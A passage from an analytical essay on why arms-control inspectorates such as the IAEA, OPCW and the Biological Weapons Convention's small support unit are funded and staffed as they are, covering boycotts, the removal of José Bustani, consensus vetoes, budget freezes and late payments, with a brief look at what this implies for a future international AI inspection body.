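The boycott soon began to hurt the United States. A congressional source told The Christian Science Monitor that the American laboratories would break up their safeguards research teams unless money arrived by April 1983. The agency could keep operating until November, but a long American absence would have slowed inspections that Washington wanted.

In January 1983 the officials who had conducted the review drafted advice to President Reagan to return to the IAEA as soon as practicable. They had agreed unanimously that IAEA safeguards were "critical" to American national security and that nothing could replace them in the near term, according to the US State Department's *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983). Congress had complicated the return by making payment conditional on a formal assurance from the IAEA Board that Israel could participate fully. Reagan ended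 the boycott in February.

Governments rarely state their reasons for funding an international body so plainly in writing. The United States returned because the inspections served it, as the political view would predict. The same document also shows how much the United States depended on the agency. Washington could cut the agency's income at once, but building a substitute would have taken years.

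The threat remained useful, and American delegates repeated it at the 1983 conference. In September 2025, Western diplomats said the United States had raised the possibility of cutting IAEA funds if members adopted an Iranian resolution against attacks on nuclear sites and moved to curtail Israel's rights, according to Naharnet's *Iran withdraws resolution banning attacks on nuclear sites following US pressure*. Iran withdrew the resolution just before the vote, saying several members had asked it to.

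### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since it opened in 1997. Members renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000, a year early. Less than two years later, the United States was trying to remove him. It asked Brazil to arrange his departure, then asked him to resign, and in March 2002 put a motion of no confidence to the 41-member Executive Council. The motion received 17 votes in favor, well short of the required two thirds, with five against and 18 abstentions.

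The United States then called a special session of all the members. Its contribution was 22 per cent of the budget, or EUR 12 million that year, and it had not yet paid half of that. Mills (2002), in *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members*, relayed an unattributed account of what Mahley, the American ambassador, had told Americans on the OPCW staff. By that account, he said that the United States was prepared to "bring the Organization down" and would pay nothing more if Bustani stayed. He also said that Washington would not accept a Russian as Director-General and would ideally like Americans to hold 18 to 19 per cent of the posts. An anonymous note is weak evidence for his exact words, but other reports agree about the money. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, diplomats later said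 the Americans had warned that Japan and others would stop paying too. Japan and the United States together covered almost half the budget.

Bustani asked the delegates whether EUR 6 million was too high a price for the organisation's independence. On 22 April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the votes of a third of the 145 members were enough to remove him. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) lists China, Russia, Brazil and Iran among the seven opponents. Many European governments voted with the United States.

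People who took part still disagree about the motive. Mahley (2002), in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, accused Bustani of overspending, withholding information and treating the Executive Council with disdain. He also revealed that Bustani had privately offered to let Washington choose an American as his deputy while publicly defending his independence. The management complaints had some substance. According to the State Department, the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections, and the GAO found weaknesses in its budgeting. Bustani blamed three years of inadequate budgets.

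Bustani's defenders attribute his removal to Iraq. He was trying to bring the country into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors to Baghdad while the Bush administration was building its case for war. John Bolton, the American official who ran the campaign against him, insisted that the issue was incompetence. But an Associated Press investigation carried by the Sun Journal quoted Avis Bohlen, one of Bolton's deputies at the time, as saying that the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go". She also said that the idea of removing Bustani had not started with Bolton. Most likely, officials already disliked how Bustani ran the organization, and Iraq made the matter urgent.

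The International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, ruled in Bustani's favour in July 2003 (*Judgment No. 2232*). It called the stated reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague" and held that members could not dismiss the head of an organisation at will, because that would expose international officials to political pressure. It set the decision aside and awarded him his lost salary and EUR 50,000 in damages. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and an Argentine diplomat, Rogelio Pfirter, had been doing it for a year.

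Late in 2002, after the dismissal, the United States gave the OPCW an extra USD 2 million, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (2003). In September 2003 it was willing to accept budget growth of up to 7.5 per cent, while most delegations wanted 5 to 6 per cent or less, according to an American cable published as Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)*. So the largest contributor wanted an organisation it trusted and was not trying to underfund it. It was then somewhat more generous than most other members.

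### Who escapes inspection

The IAEA's success largely excludes nuclear-armed states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states as nuclear powers and does not oblige them to accept safeguards. They have volunteered some civilian sites, and the agency inspects a few of them. India's agreement covers only the plants that India chose to classify as civilian. Washington and Moscow sent their own inspectors to check each other's long-range nuclear weapons under the START treaties, until Russia halted the visits in 2022. The IAEA, the world's largest inspectorate, therefore spends most of its effort on countries without nuclear weapons, and the states with the most nuclear weapons are among its largest funders.

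The OPCW better shows whether great powers will pay for their own inspection, because the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the same rules for every member. The great powers have paid, with some reluctance. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Bustani said one member had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report, and that he had to insist on equal access in all countries. Yet OPCW inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy the two largest declared stockpiles. Both governments had already decided they could do without those weapons, which made it much easier to let inspectors in.

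This problem would be harder for an AI body meant to bind the leading powers. The United States and China lead in the technology, would owe about two fifths of any budget based on the UN scale, and show no sign of wanting to give AI up. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI institution will have to balance global representation against the role of the leading AI powers. Reserved seats may persuade those powers to join, but the IAEA had reserved seats too, and its strongest members still exempted themselves. If the political view is right, the two countries will pay for real inspections only if each wants to inspect the other's data centres more than it objects to having its own inspected.

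### Authority that members did not plan for

Several scholars think this account portrays treaty bodies as too passive. Robert Brown, a political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Authority* (2015) that governments came to defer to the IAEA because they found its expertise and neutrality useful, which gave it authority beyond its formal powers. Roehrlich's history gives the agency's officials a larger role. One contributor to an RJISSF roundtable on the book asked whether those officials had deliberately used the agency's contradictory mandate to preserve it as a place for diplomacy. Findlay, writing for UNIDIR, advises secretariats to make themselves indispensable, and observes that great powers may bully such bodies but rarely try to close them.

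The argument is strongest for an agency's findings and public statements. The IAEA's Director General can seek a special inspection without asking the Board, and can assemble the case against a suspected violator. The test-ban organisation publicly criticises nuclear tests by states that never signed its treaty. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which undercut the American case for war. When Washington opposed his reappointment two years later, it found almost no support and dropped its opposition. ElBaradei led a better-known agency than Bustani had, and by then inspectors had failed to find the weapons.

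Expertise has helped agencies much less in getting money and access. Despite its expertise, the IAEA has no right to inspect the nuclear powers' arsenals, and its two largest contributors do not pay on time. An agency also needs staff and years of fieldwork before anyone defers to it. The BWC's support unit carries out no inspections, so it has had no chance to earn that kind of reputation.

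## The view that the founding treaty fixes the size of the body

The BWC's support unit has never inspected anything because the convention provides for no inspectors, and many lawyers think this omission is the main reason the unit is so small. They argue that a treaty that starts without an organisation seldom gets one. While a treaty is being negotiated, a government that wants inspectors can refuse to sign without them. Once it is in force, members that dislike inspection already have the ban they wanted and can decline to add anything to it. Finance ministries get used to a small bill, and defence laboratories and drug companies plan on not being inspected. Such a treaty also has nobody whose job is to ask for more money. The head of an inspectorate regularly sends members a draft budget, but the BWC had no permanent staff of its own for its first 31 years.

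Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that the BWC's body will stay small as long as a few members still object, even if inspection methods improve and most powerful states come to want inspections.

### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It destroyed its stocks and dismantled its weapons plants or converted them to peaceful uses, according to the US State Department (2001). Nixon's advisers thought these weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. Because the United States had already given up its biological weapons, it had less reason to bargain hard over inspections.

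Britain had proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The superpowers still held large stocks of chemical weapons and were unlikely to give them up without inspections. The Soviet Union, which resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, accepted the split in 1971, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its text does not provide for a council, staff or budget. It provided for only one review conference, so members had to decide in 1980 to hold a second (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit*, 2018). The Soviet Union joined the convention while secretly running a huge biological weapons programme.

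The founding treaty lacks inspectors largely because of two powerful states, one with little interest in checking compliance and the other determined to prevent it, as the political view would predict. The treaty does not explain that original choice, so the lock-in argument depends on the narrower claim that the choice outlasted the circumstances that produced it.

### From yearly reports to a draft protocol

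The first measures that members added under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were cheap. In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly information about their research centres and about unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added vaccine plants, national laws and past weapons or defence programmes. Nobody checks the reports or penalises a member that sends none. By December 2025, 117 members had reported that year, a record for the sixth year in a row, according to Guthrie (2025), who writes the CBW Events reports on BWC meetings. More than a third of members had not reported.

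The 1991 conference also asked government experts to study whether inspection was possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some needed no visit, such as monitoring scientific publications or watching sites by satellite. Others would put inspectors on site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or carry out medical examinations. The experts concluded that some of these measures would strengthen the convention and could be "useful to varying degrees in enhancing confidence" that members were complying, but they did not say that inspectors would reliably find a hidden weapons programme.

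Members had decided in 1991 that a majority, rather than all of them, could call a special conference to consider the experts' report, and a majority did so. The conference met in September 1994 and set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding agreement. By late 1996 the group had spent only eight weeks on substantive negotiations. It began work on a draft protocol in July 1997, and in April 2001 its chairman offered compromises on every point still in dispute. Under the protocol, members would have declared their most relevant sites, received visits and allowed investigations of suspected violations, and a new organisation would have run the system.

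At the next session, in July 2001, the United States rejected the text and said that redrafting could not fix it. The group disbanded in August without agreeing on a report of its work. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegates wanted to continue without the United States, and only the need for consensus stopped them.

### Why the United States rejected the protocol

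The official American explanation was partly technical. Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to catch cheats. VEREX had also been cautious about this. But the protocol's supporters mostly argued that declarations and visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive, which is a lower standard than certain detection. Britain and other countries ran practice visits to laboratories and drug plants in the 1990s and found that hosts could protect their secrets. Because the hosts were willing, these trials could not show how the system would work against a determined violator, but they were a reason to keep testing.

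Mahley also said that the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The United States had the most to protect, with the largest biotechnology industry and the largest biodefence programme. The main American drug industry association opposed routine visits to its members' plants. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small plant from commercial equipment, to see how easily terrorists could make germ weapons, and had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called the projects defensive, but the government would have found them awkward to declare.

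Critics saw the rejection as hostility to arms control in general. In the same year the Bush administration also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Sims, a lecturer in international relations in London, and two colleagues called the rejection of the biological weapons protocol "a huge mistake" in the title of a paper that August. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration proposed alternatives, including easier extradition of people who commit crimes with biological weapons, strict rules on access to dangerous microorganisms and a code of conduct for scientists. Some of these went beyond the protocol, but each government would have carried them out through its own laws, without an international inspectorate.

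Concern about secrets is the best-supported explanation for the American refusal, because American negotiators under President Clinton had already worked to narrow the visits. General hostility to treaties may explain why the United States abandoned the talks instead of asking for changes, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the Bush administration was willing to give the OPCW a larger budget in 2003. Other governments, including China and Iran, also disliked parts of the text, but because the United States refused it, they did not have to say whether they would have accepted it.

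### A unit of three, then four

On the last day of the next Review Conference, in late 2001, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the members adjourned for a year rather than let the conference fail. When they returned in November 2002, they agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national legislation, laboratory security and disease surveillance. In *U.S. Strategy for Achieving Meaningful Progress Through Annual Meetings* (2003), the United States presented better export controls and stronger public health defences as progress against the threat.

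In 2006 members created the Implementation Support Unit, with three full-time posts, to organise these meetings. They did not add a fourth post until 2022, and then only for the years 2023 to 2027.

The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001, but its mandate still exists. When members set up a new working group in 2022, they stated that the new group did not replace or change the 1994 mandate. One government could stop the Ad Hoc Group's work, but abolishing the group also required consensus.

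### The Working Group of 2023 to 2026

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, said it broke a "21-year-old deadlock". Members put verification back on the agenda and told the new Working Group to find ways to "strengthen and institutionalise" the convention. They gave the group fifteen days of meetings a year and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

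The BWC Working Group's most concrete task was to design two small bodies, which delegates call mechanisms. One would advise members on new science. In the drafts, it has a large Review Group, a smaller Reporting Committee and temporary groups for particular subjects. The other would help members, especially poorer ones, use biology for peaceful purposes. All members would sit in its Advisory Group, a small Steering Group would oversee projects, and a fund would pay for them. Neither mechanism would carry out inspections, but the chair's October 2025 draft still called for three more posts in the support unit to serve them, for a total of seven.

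In December 2024 the United States and ten co-sponsors went much further, proposing a BWC organisation with an annual conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Its staff would make "familiarization visits" to government laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and to the headquarters of national biodefence programmes. They would arrange the visits well in advance and would see no military or commercial secrets. The council and the conference could vote when consensus failed. According to CBW Events, American delegates put the cost at about half that of the OPCW. A revised version of the proposal, *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization* (United States, 2024), says only that the cost could be "substantially lower". Other delegations welcomed the idea but wanted more detail. The Americans rejected one delegation's suggestion that the visits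 be voluntary.

Kazakhstan has promoted a rival design since September 2020, when its president proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety. Its *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* proposed making the agency accountable to the UN Security Council. By late 2024 the proposal was on its third version, and "Safety" in the agency's name had been changed to "Security". According to Kazakhstan (2024), many delegations agreed that the convention suffered from an "institutional deficit". They still disagreed about who should control the agency. Russia said it could support an agency that reported to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, but other delegations insisted that the agency answer to the convention's members.

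American policy had changed a great deal since 2001, though not completely. In 2023 the United States was open to possibly negotiating a supplementary agreement, and in December 2025 it held an event in Geneva on a presidential proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the convention. But in August 2026 American delegates were again questioning references to "legally-binding" verification.

### A missed deadline and a one-day meeting

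The Working Group failed to finish during its week of meetings in December 2025. Its members had agreed on about half of the draft and had not read the last third together. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. Russia spoke more often than anyone else, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time.

The annual Meeting of States Parties was scheduled for the following three days but lasted one. Russia objected to the arrangements for observers, as it had in the previous two years. The chair suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to take 20 minutes but took 90, and then announced that the meeting would deal only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke afterwards and none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more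 consultations* (2025). Delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing.

In February 2026 the Working Group reached agreement on about 70 per cent of the text. Delegates approved the paragraph on enlarging the support unit but left the number of new posts blank, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft in formal or informal meetings. That figure measures the amount of text, and the rest included some of the hardest subjects:

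- **Trade restrictions.** The convention promises members the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refused export licences, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might help a weapons programme. Delegates settled part of this text in August.
- **Donors.** The United States objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union. Everyone else who spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands said that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not.
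- **Verification.** The draft would create another working group to develop inspection measures, including possible legally binding ones. Delegates agreed on most of its agenda in August but not on everything about its legal form.
- **Consensus.** Russia wanted to write the consensus rule into the new bodies, and Germany wanted to keep the words in brackets, meaning not yet agreed.

On the last afternoon, delegates could not agree even on whether the Advisory Group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The United States wanted "may", the weakest of the three, and Iran wanted "will", the strongest.

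### How one or two states can block money and posts

Under the consensus rule, the member willing to pay least sets the budget. Suppose 187 of the BWC's 189 members would accept a budget of USD 10 million, and the other two would accept no more than USD 2 million. The budget would be USD 2 million, whereas under a two-thirds rule 126 members could adopt the larger one. CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025) likewise argues that if members had to pay assessed contributions into the cooperation fund, they would have to set its budget by consensus, and the sum would probably be low.

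A large membership makes objections more likely. The December 2025 meeting had 119 delegations. If each had a one per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that none would object is 0.99 to the power of 119, or about 30 per cent. This is only an illustration, because real governments influence one another and lone objectors often give way.

A state can block discussion of the budget without opposing the spending. In December 2025, Russia's complaint about observers kept the members from adopting the rules of procedure they needed to hold a substantive meeting. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025), which they had to abandon, set aside time on the third day for the budget and the support unit's annual report. Members had not properly discussed either subject since 2022, though their short procedural meetings still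 made the decisions needed to hold the next year's sessions.

The Working Group's report can fail in the same way. No paragraph is final until members accept the whole report, so an unresolved dispute over export licences could block the support unit's new posts even if no government opposes them. If the group adopts the report, the Review Conference in 2027 must still approve the recommendations, and delegates there are likely to reopen the text. Governments must also agree to pay, and in December 2025 many delegates were already struggling to persuade theirs to accept larger contributions.

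Delay also helps a government that wants a smaller unit, since both the fourth post and the unit itself lapse unless the 2027 Review Conference renews them. Such a government only has to withhold its agreement. The October 2025 draft would have reversed this by making the fourth post permanent and keeping the unit in operation unless members decided otherwise. Any one supporter could then have prevented the unit's closure by withholding agreement. This may be the draft's most valuable change for the unit, and it would cost almost nothing.

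The Working Group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, tried to limit the power of lone objectors. In December 2025 he began refusing amendments that only one delegation supported, telling members that "consensus here is not a veto". This saved time, but any member could still reject the final report. It also works poorly against two states that support each other's amendments. A week before the August 2026 session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more fully in international forums, and their statement named the BWC.

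### How binding the founding treaty is

The history since 2001 fits the lock-in argument well in one respect. The institution stayed small even though the objectors and their reasons changed. The United States stopped the protocol, Russia later blocked the annual meetings, and in August 2026 the United States alone opposed outside donors. If politics were the only explanation, we would expect more growth once the United States had moved from rejecting a BWC organisation to proposing one.

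Yet the convention restricts its members less than their own habits do, such as deciding by consensus, which they chose for the Working Group in 2022. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of members accept it, though it binds only those that do. A majority could therefore give itself an organisation with inspectors, and a smaller group of states could do the same through a separate treaty. They have held back largely because a system without Russia, China or the United States would leave out some of the countries they most want to inspect. The lack of an organisation in 1972 made growth harder, but the obstacle is so hard to get round because the other members want the great powers inside the system.

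In August 2026, according to CBW Events, a few delegates asked privately whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use, would be an obvious choice. It would suit investigations of alleged attacks, and it contains no promise of technological cooperation to argue over. But it does not ban developing or possessing the weapons, so it would be an odd basis for inspecting laboratories.

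The Working Group's last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to adopt the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus and to give the new mechanisms "the people and resources they need", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Bencini had warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Many governments might then refuse to pay for another four years of talks. If the Working Group adopts the report and the 2027 Review Conference approves it, the convention will gain two advisory mechanisms and probably a few more staff. The new talks on verification would report to the Review Conference due in 2032, and some delegates estimate that a full organisation is still a decade or more away.

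## The view that the way members pay keeps budgets short

Even if the BWC's members agree on a larger organisation, they will have to pay for it every year, and some former diplomats think the usual way of paying leaves such bodies short of money. In their view, this can happen even when no government wants weak inspections and all members have approved the work. A member can pay late and still benefit from the safety that inspectors provide. Governments that disagree about the budget often settle on last year's figure, and inflation then reduces its value without anyone voting for a cut. Members with a favourite programme pay for it separately, which gives them less reason to raise the general budget.

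### Why members pay late

Economists call the first part of this argument the free-rider problem. Suppose that an extra euro spent on inspections prevents five euros' worth of harm, spread evenly over the IAEA's 180 members. Each member gets back less than three cents for every euro it gives, so none would pay voluntarily, although the spending is worth five times its cost. A member that received a quarter of the benefit would get back 1.25 euros and might pay for the inspections alone. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument about NATO in 1966, predicting that an alliance's large members would carry more than their share of the cost while the small ones took advantage of them.

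Assessed contributions oblige every member to pay, but the IAEA can do little to a member that does not pay on time. The agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the due date at 1 January or 30 days after the Director General requests payment, whichever is later. According to Carlson and Tilemann, the only penalty is that members more than two years in arrears lose their vote. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Carlson and Tilemann think the IAEA's rule has been enough to prevent long defaults.

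The penalty still lets members delay much of what they owe. The IAEA charges its largest contributor, the United States, a base rate of 25 per cent, or about EUR 110 million for 2026. The United States could therefore owe almost EUR 220 million, half of the agency's yearly regular budget, and keep its vote. The same penalty would have almost no effect in the BWC, because its members decide by consensus instead of voting.

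The free-rider theory explains the number of late payers better than it explains the amount unpaid. More than half of the IAEA's members had not paid their 2026 contributions by early June, but most of them owe little. The 21 members at the bottom of the scale owe roughly EUR 4,000 each. Carlson and Tilemann blame the crisis on the United States and China. By Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, these two should be the most reliable payers, because inspections obviously suffer without their contributions. Japan, South Korea and Australia contribute much less but pay in full and on time.

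### Zero growth

Since the 1960s, the main Western contributors to UN organisations have consulted one another through an informal alliance called the Geneva Group. Membership of these organisations was growing quickly as colonies became independent, and the group wanted to hold down the cost. According to Carlson and Tilemann, in the 1980s it began to impose zero real growth on organisations throughout the UN system, whatever their work. This policy lets a budget rise only with inflation. It later became the stricter zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same figure each year.

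The harm from a budget freeze builds up over time. At 3 per cent annual inflation, prices rise by about 34 per cent in ten years. A budget frozen at EUR 100 million then buys what EUR 74.4 million bought at the start, and members would have to raise it to about EUR 134 million to restore its value.

Even zero real growth amounts to a cut if there is more to inspect. The table supposes that an organisation starts with EUR 100 million and that its workload grows by 2 per cent a year:

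| Policy | Budget after ten years | Value at the original prices | Value per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget follows inflation and workload | EUR 164 million | EUR 122 million | 100% of the original |
| Zero real growth | EUR 134 million | EUR 100 million | 82% |
| Zero nominal growth | EUR 100 million | EUR 74 million | 61% |

Salaries make a budget freeze harder to manage. An inspectorate spends much of its money on staff and must match pay rises set by the UN system. If salaries start at 70 per cent of a frozen budget and rise by 3 per cent a year, they take up 94 per cent of it after ten years and all of it shortly after the twelfth. In practice, managers leave posts empty long before that, so the organisation loses staff even though its budget has not been cut.

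Something similar happened at the OPCW. *OPCW*, a post on The Trench blog about the 2021 members' conference, quotes then Director-General Fernando Arias as saying that after a decade of losses to inflation, the organisation could not maintain its programmes under zero nominal growth. Members partly relaxed the freeze in the 2022–2023 budget, which passed by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. According to the OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the increase for 2024–2025 followed further warnings, which the external auditor supported. Members can therefore reverse a freeze, at least where they are willing to vote.

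The IAEA's members could also vote, but they prefer consensus, and the freeze has lasted longer there. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee that repeated zero nominal growth meant real cuts, which the agency could not sustain without harming its programmes. It said safeguards would probably need more money. It still supported another frozen budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". This is good evidence that deciding by consensus can hold spending below what many members think necessary.

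But budget freezes cannot explain why the bodies differ so much in size. The IAEA, the OPCW and the BWC all base their contributions on the UN scale, and all have members that pay late. If the OPCW's budget stayed frozen while prices rose by 3 per cent a year, its real value would take more than 120 years to fall to that of the BWC's budget today. The way members pay can weaken an inspectorate over time, but something else must explain why only some treaties have one.

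### The IAEA's cash crisis of 2026

Late payment causes shortages much faster than inflation does. By November 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, was describing a serious cash shortage. The EU (2025) replied that all its member states had paid in full for that year and earlier ones. By May 2026, unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached EUR 124.2 million, equal to nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The EU (2026) called the increase unprecedented.

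The agency nevertheless spent 99.8 per cent of its regular budget in 2025. Its auditor approved the accounts, and the EU described its overall financial health as stable. The shortage hardly showed in the year's spending because an organisation can keep working for a while by using up its cash. The danger comes when it starts a new year with little cash left and the same members still have not paid.

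In June 2026 Grossi told the Board of Governors that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). He also warned that it might be unable to meet its legal obligations. Safeguards agreements bind the agency as well as the states it inspects, so it cannot drop inspections the way it might drop a training course. The United States and China, which together owe nearly half the budget, were both paying late.

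The agency did not shut down in August. Inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant from 12 to 15 September, and in November the agency told members that it was ready to resume its other work in Iran at short notice (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Presumably the agency had received or saved enough money to keep the inspectors working. But Carlson and Tilemann still described a financial crisis in September, and they point out that uncertainty itself adds costs because the agency has to reschedule some activities and cancel others.

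The agency has proposed, with the EU's support, raising its working capital fund to a twelfth of the regular budget, or about EUR 37 million. That would cover a month of spending, which is useful if a large member pays a few weeks late, but it would have covered less than a third of the contributions outstanding in May.

### Why late money cannot simply be spent later

A contribution that arrives in December is worth less to an inspectorate than the same sum in January. Since the 1980s, the United States has usually paid international organisations late in the year, partly because its own financial year begins in October. Managers put off hiring and travel when they are unsure of the money. When the money arrives, they cannot carry out a year's inspections in the last few weeks, and their authority to spend it expires at the end of the year.

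At the OPCW, money that members pay too late for it to be of use counts as a "cash surplus" under the financial rules, and members can use it to reduce their later contributions. The OPCW budget decision for 2026 and 2027 avoids the term because it can mislead readers about the cause. Most of the surplus comes from late payments, but a government might reasonably ask why an organisation with a surplus needs a bigger budget.

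The OPCW had EUR 3.4 million left over from 2023. Members decided how to use it only in November 2025, after an audit. They put about half towards computer systems and the security of the headquarters, which demonstrators had broken into in 2021, and divided the rest between the general budgets for 2026 and 2027 and the OPCW's work in Syria. Contributions meant for one year's inspections can therefore be spent on building security three years later.

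The OPCW has also relied on members that pay early. Melono (2021), then its Deputy Director-General, told a financial advisory body that some governments had relieved serious cash shortages by paying the next year's dues before the current year ended. Early payments help cover spending in December but leave less to collect in January. She expected the OPCW to need its reserve again that year, only months after refilling it.

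By November 2026 these methods were no longer enough. The OPCW was about EUR 20 million short, more than twice the target for its reserve. The United States owes about EUR 17.6 million a year, so even if it had paid nothing for 2026, other members would account for the last few million. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, ordered the December pause to review the situation and warned that operations might stop from 1 January.

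Small treaty offices have even less protection, because the UN hosts their meetings but does not lend them the money. An August 2017 meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which is financed in much the same way as the BWC, was cancelled because of unpaid dues. The BWC's support unit nearly lost its contracts that spring. The working capital fund that BWC members created in 2018 can cover a shortfall until dues arrive, but it depends on donations and shrinks if the dues never come.

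### Voluntary money and the Syria mission

Many governments insist on a frozen budget without meaning to stop the work. Carlson and Tilemann describe members that held down the IAEA's regular budget and then gave extra money for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor of this kind, and China has become one. Nuclear security, which includes protecting radioactive material from theft, depends so heavily on these donations that the EU complained about it again in 2026.

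A donor that makes a voluntary contribution can choose the project, ask for results and stop paying if it is disappointed, all without having to persuade 180 other governments. The recipient gets money that it might not otherwise get, sometimes quickly. When Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons in 2013 and 2014, Danish and Norwegian ships carried the most dangerous chemicals out of the country, and the United States destroyed many of them aboard a ship at sea. The OPCW's regular budget could not have paid for this operation.

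The same arrangement has worked less well for funding years of inspection in Syria. The OPCW has reported monthly on the Syrian programme since 2013. When Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, inspectors gained a chance to find out what his government had hidden, and the secretariat told members that this would require substantially more resources. In November 2025 members created a special fund for the mission and put EUR 438,498 into it, about 0.5% of the OPCW's 2026 budget. South Korea welcomed this in its *Biennial Program and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) as the first time the budget had included such a fund. But members also decided that voluntary contributions should remain the mission's main source of money "insofar as sustainable", and that the fund would set no precedent. In the same decision, they encouraged the secretariat to move all core activities gradually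 into the regular budget.

Within a year the mission was in trouble for lack of money. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as the new Syrian government was making progress. Deutsch reported that in November an internal OPCW document raised the possibility of pausing the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. By then Syria was cooperating, and the inspectors had found weapons to destroy.

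The UN as a whole has come to depend on earmarked contributions, which donors reserve for particular purposes. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), the political scientist Erin Graham argues that changes to the funding rules, which looked minor when governments made them, let individual donors strike separate bargains with UN bodies. All members may still vote on the general programme, but donors increasingly decide which parts of it happen. Some governments have shifted much further than others. In 2024 the United States gave UN organisations USD 3.2 billion in assessed contributions and USD 11 billion in voluntary ones, while China gave USD 2.2 billion in assessed contributions and USD 265 million in voluntary ones, according to *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (Schaefer, 2026).

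Voluntary funding can harm an inspectorate more than an aid agency. If the states that worry about a country pay for inspections there, that country can say that the inspectors work for its enemies. Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary money can weaken the IAEA's neutral character. Careful management reduces the risk, but a regular budget that the inspected country also pays into is easier to defend.

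### The case for restraint

The large contributors have some good reasons to keep budgets down. Schaefer, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that the UN charges the United States more than 184 other members combined for its regular and peacekeeping budgets. The members that pay least owe less than USD 40,000 each and have the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. A majority can therefore approve programmes that other members will pay for. The IAEA and the OPCW require a two-thirds majority, but this is a weak safeguard for the largest contributors when so many members pay almost nothing.

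International organisations also duplicate one another's work and seldom close programmes voluntarily. The IAEA's 99.8 per cent spending rate could mean that it has no money to spare, or only that its managers spend whatever they have. A budget freeze forces managers to choose what to fund, and the EU credits the IAEA with finding savings under pressure, including in staff benefits. The United States is not the only member that wants savings. When the General Assembly approved a UN budget for 2026 that abolished 2,900 posts, China called for less bureaucracy and Japan for stronger budget discipline, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

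Schaefer argues that withholding money has been the most effective way to make reluctant organisations reform. His main example is a 1999 law, named after Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, under which the United States offered to pay its arrears to the UN in return for lower assessments and changes in management. The UN then cut the largest contributor's share of its regular budget from 25 to 22 per cent. The IAEA's base rate for the United States is still 25 per cent, and the richer members pay extra towards safeguards to cover a discount for some poorer ones.

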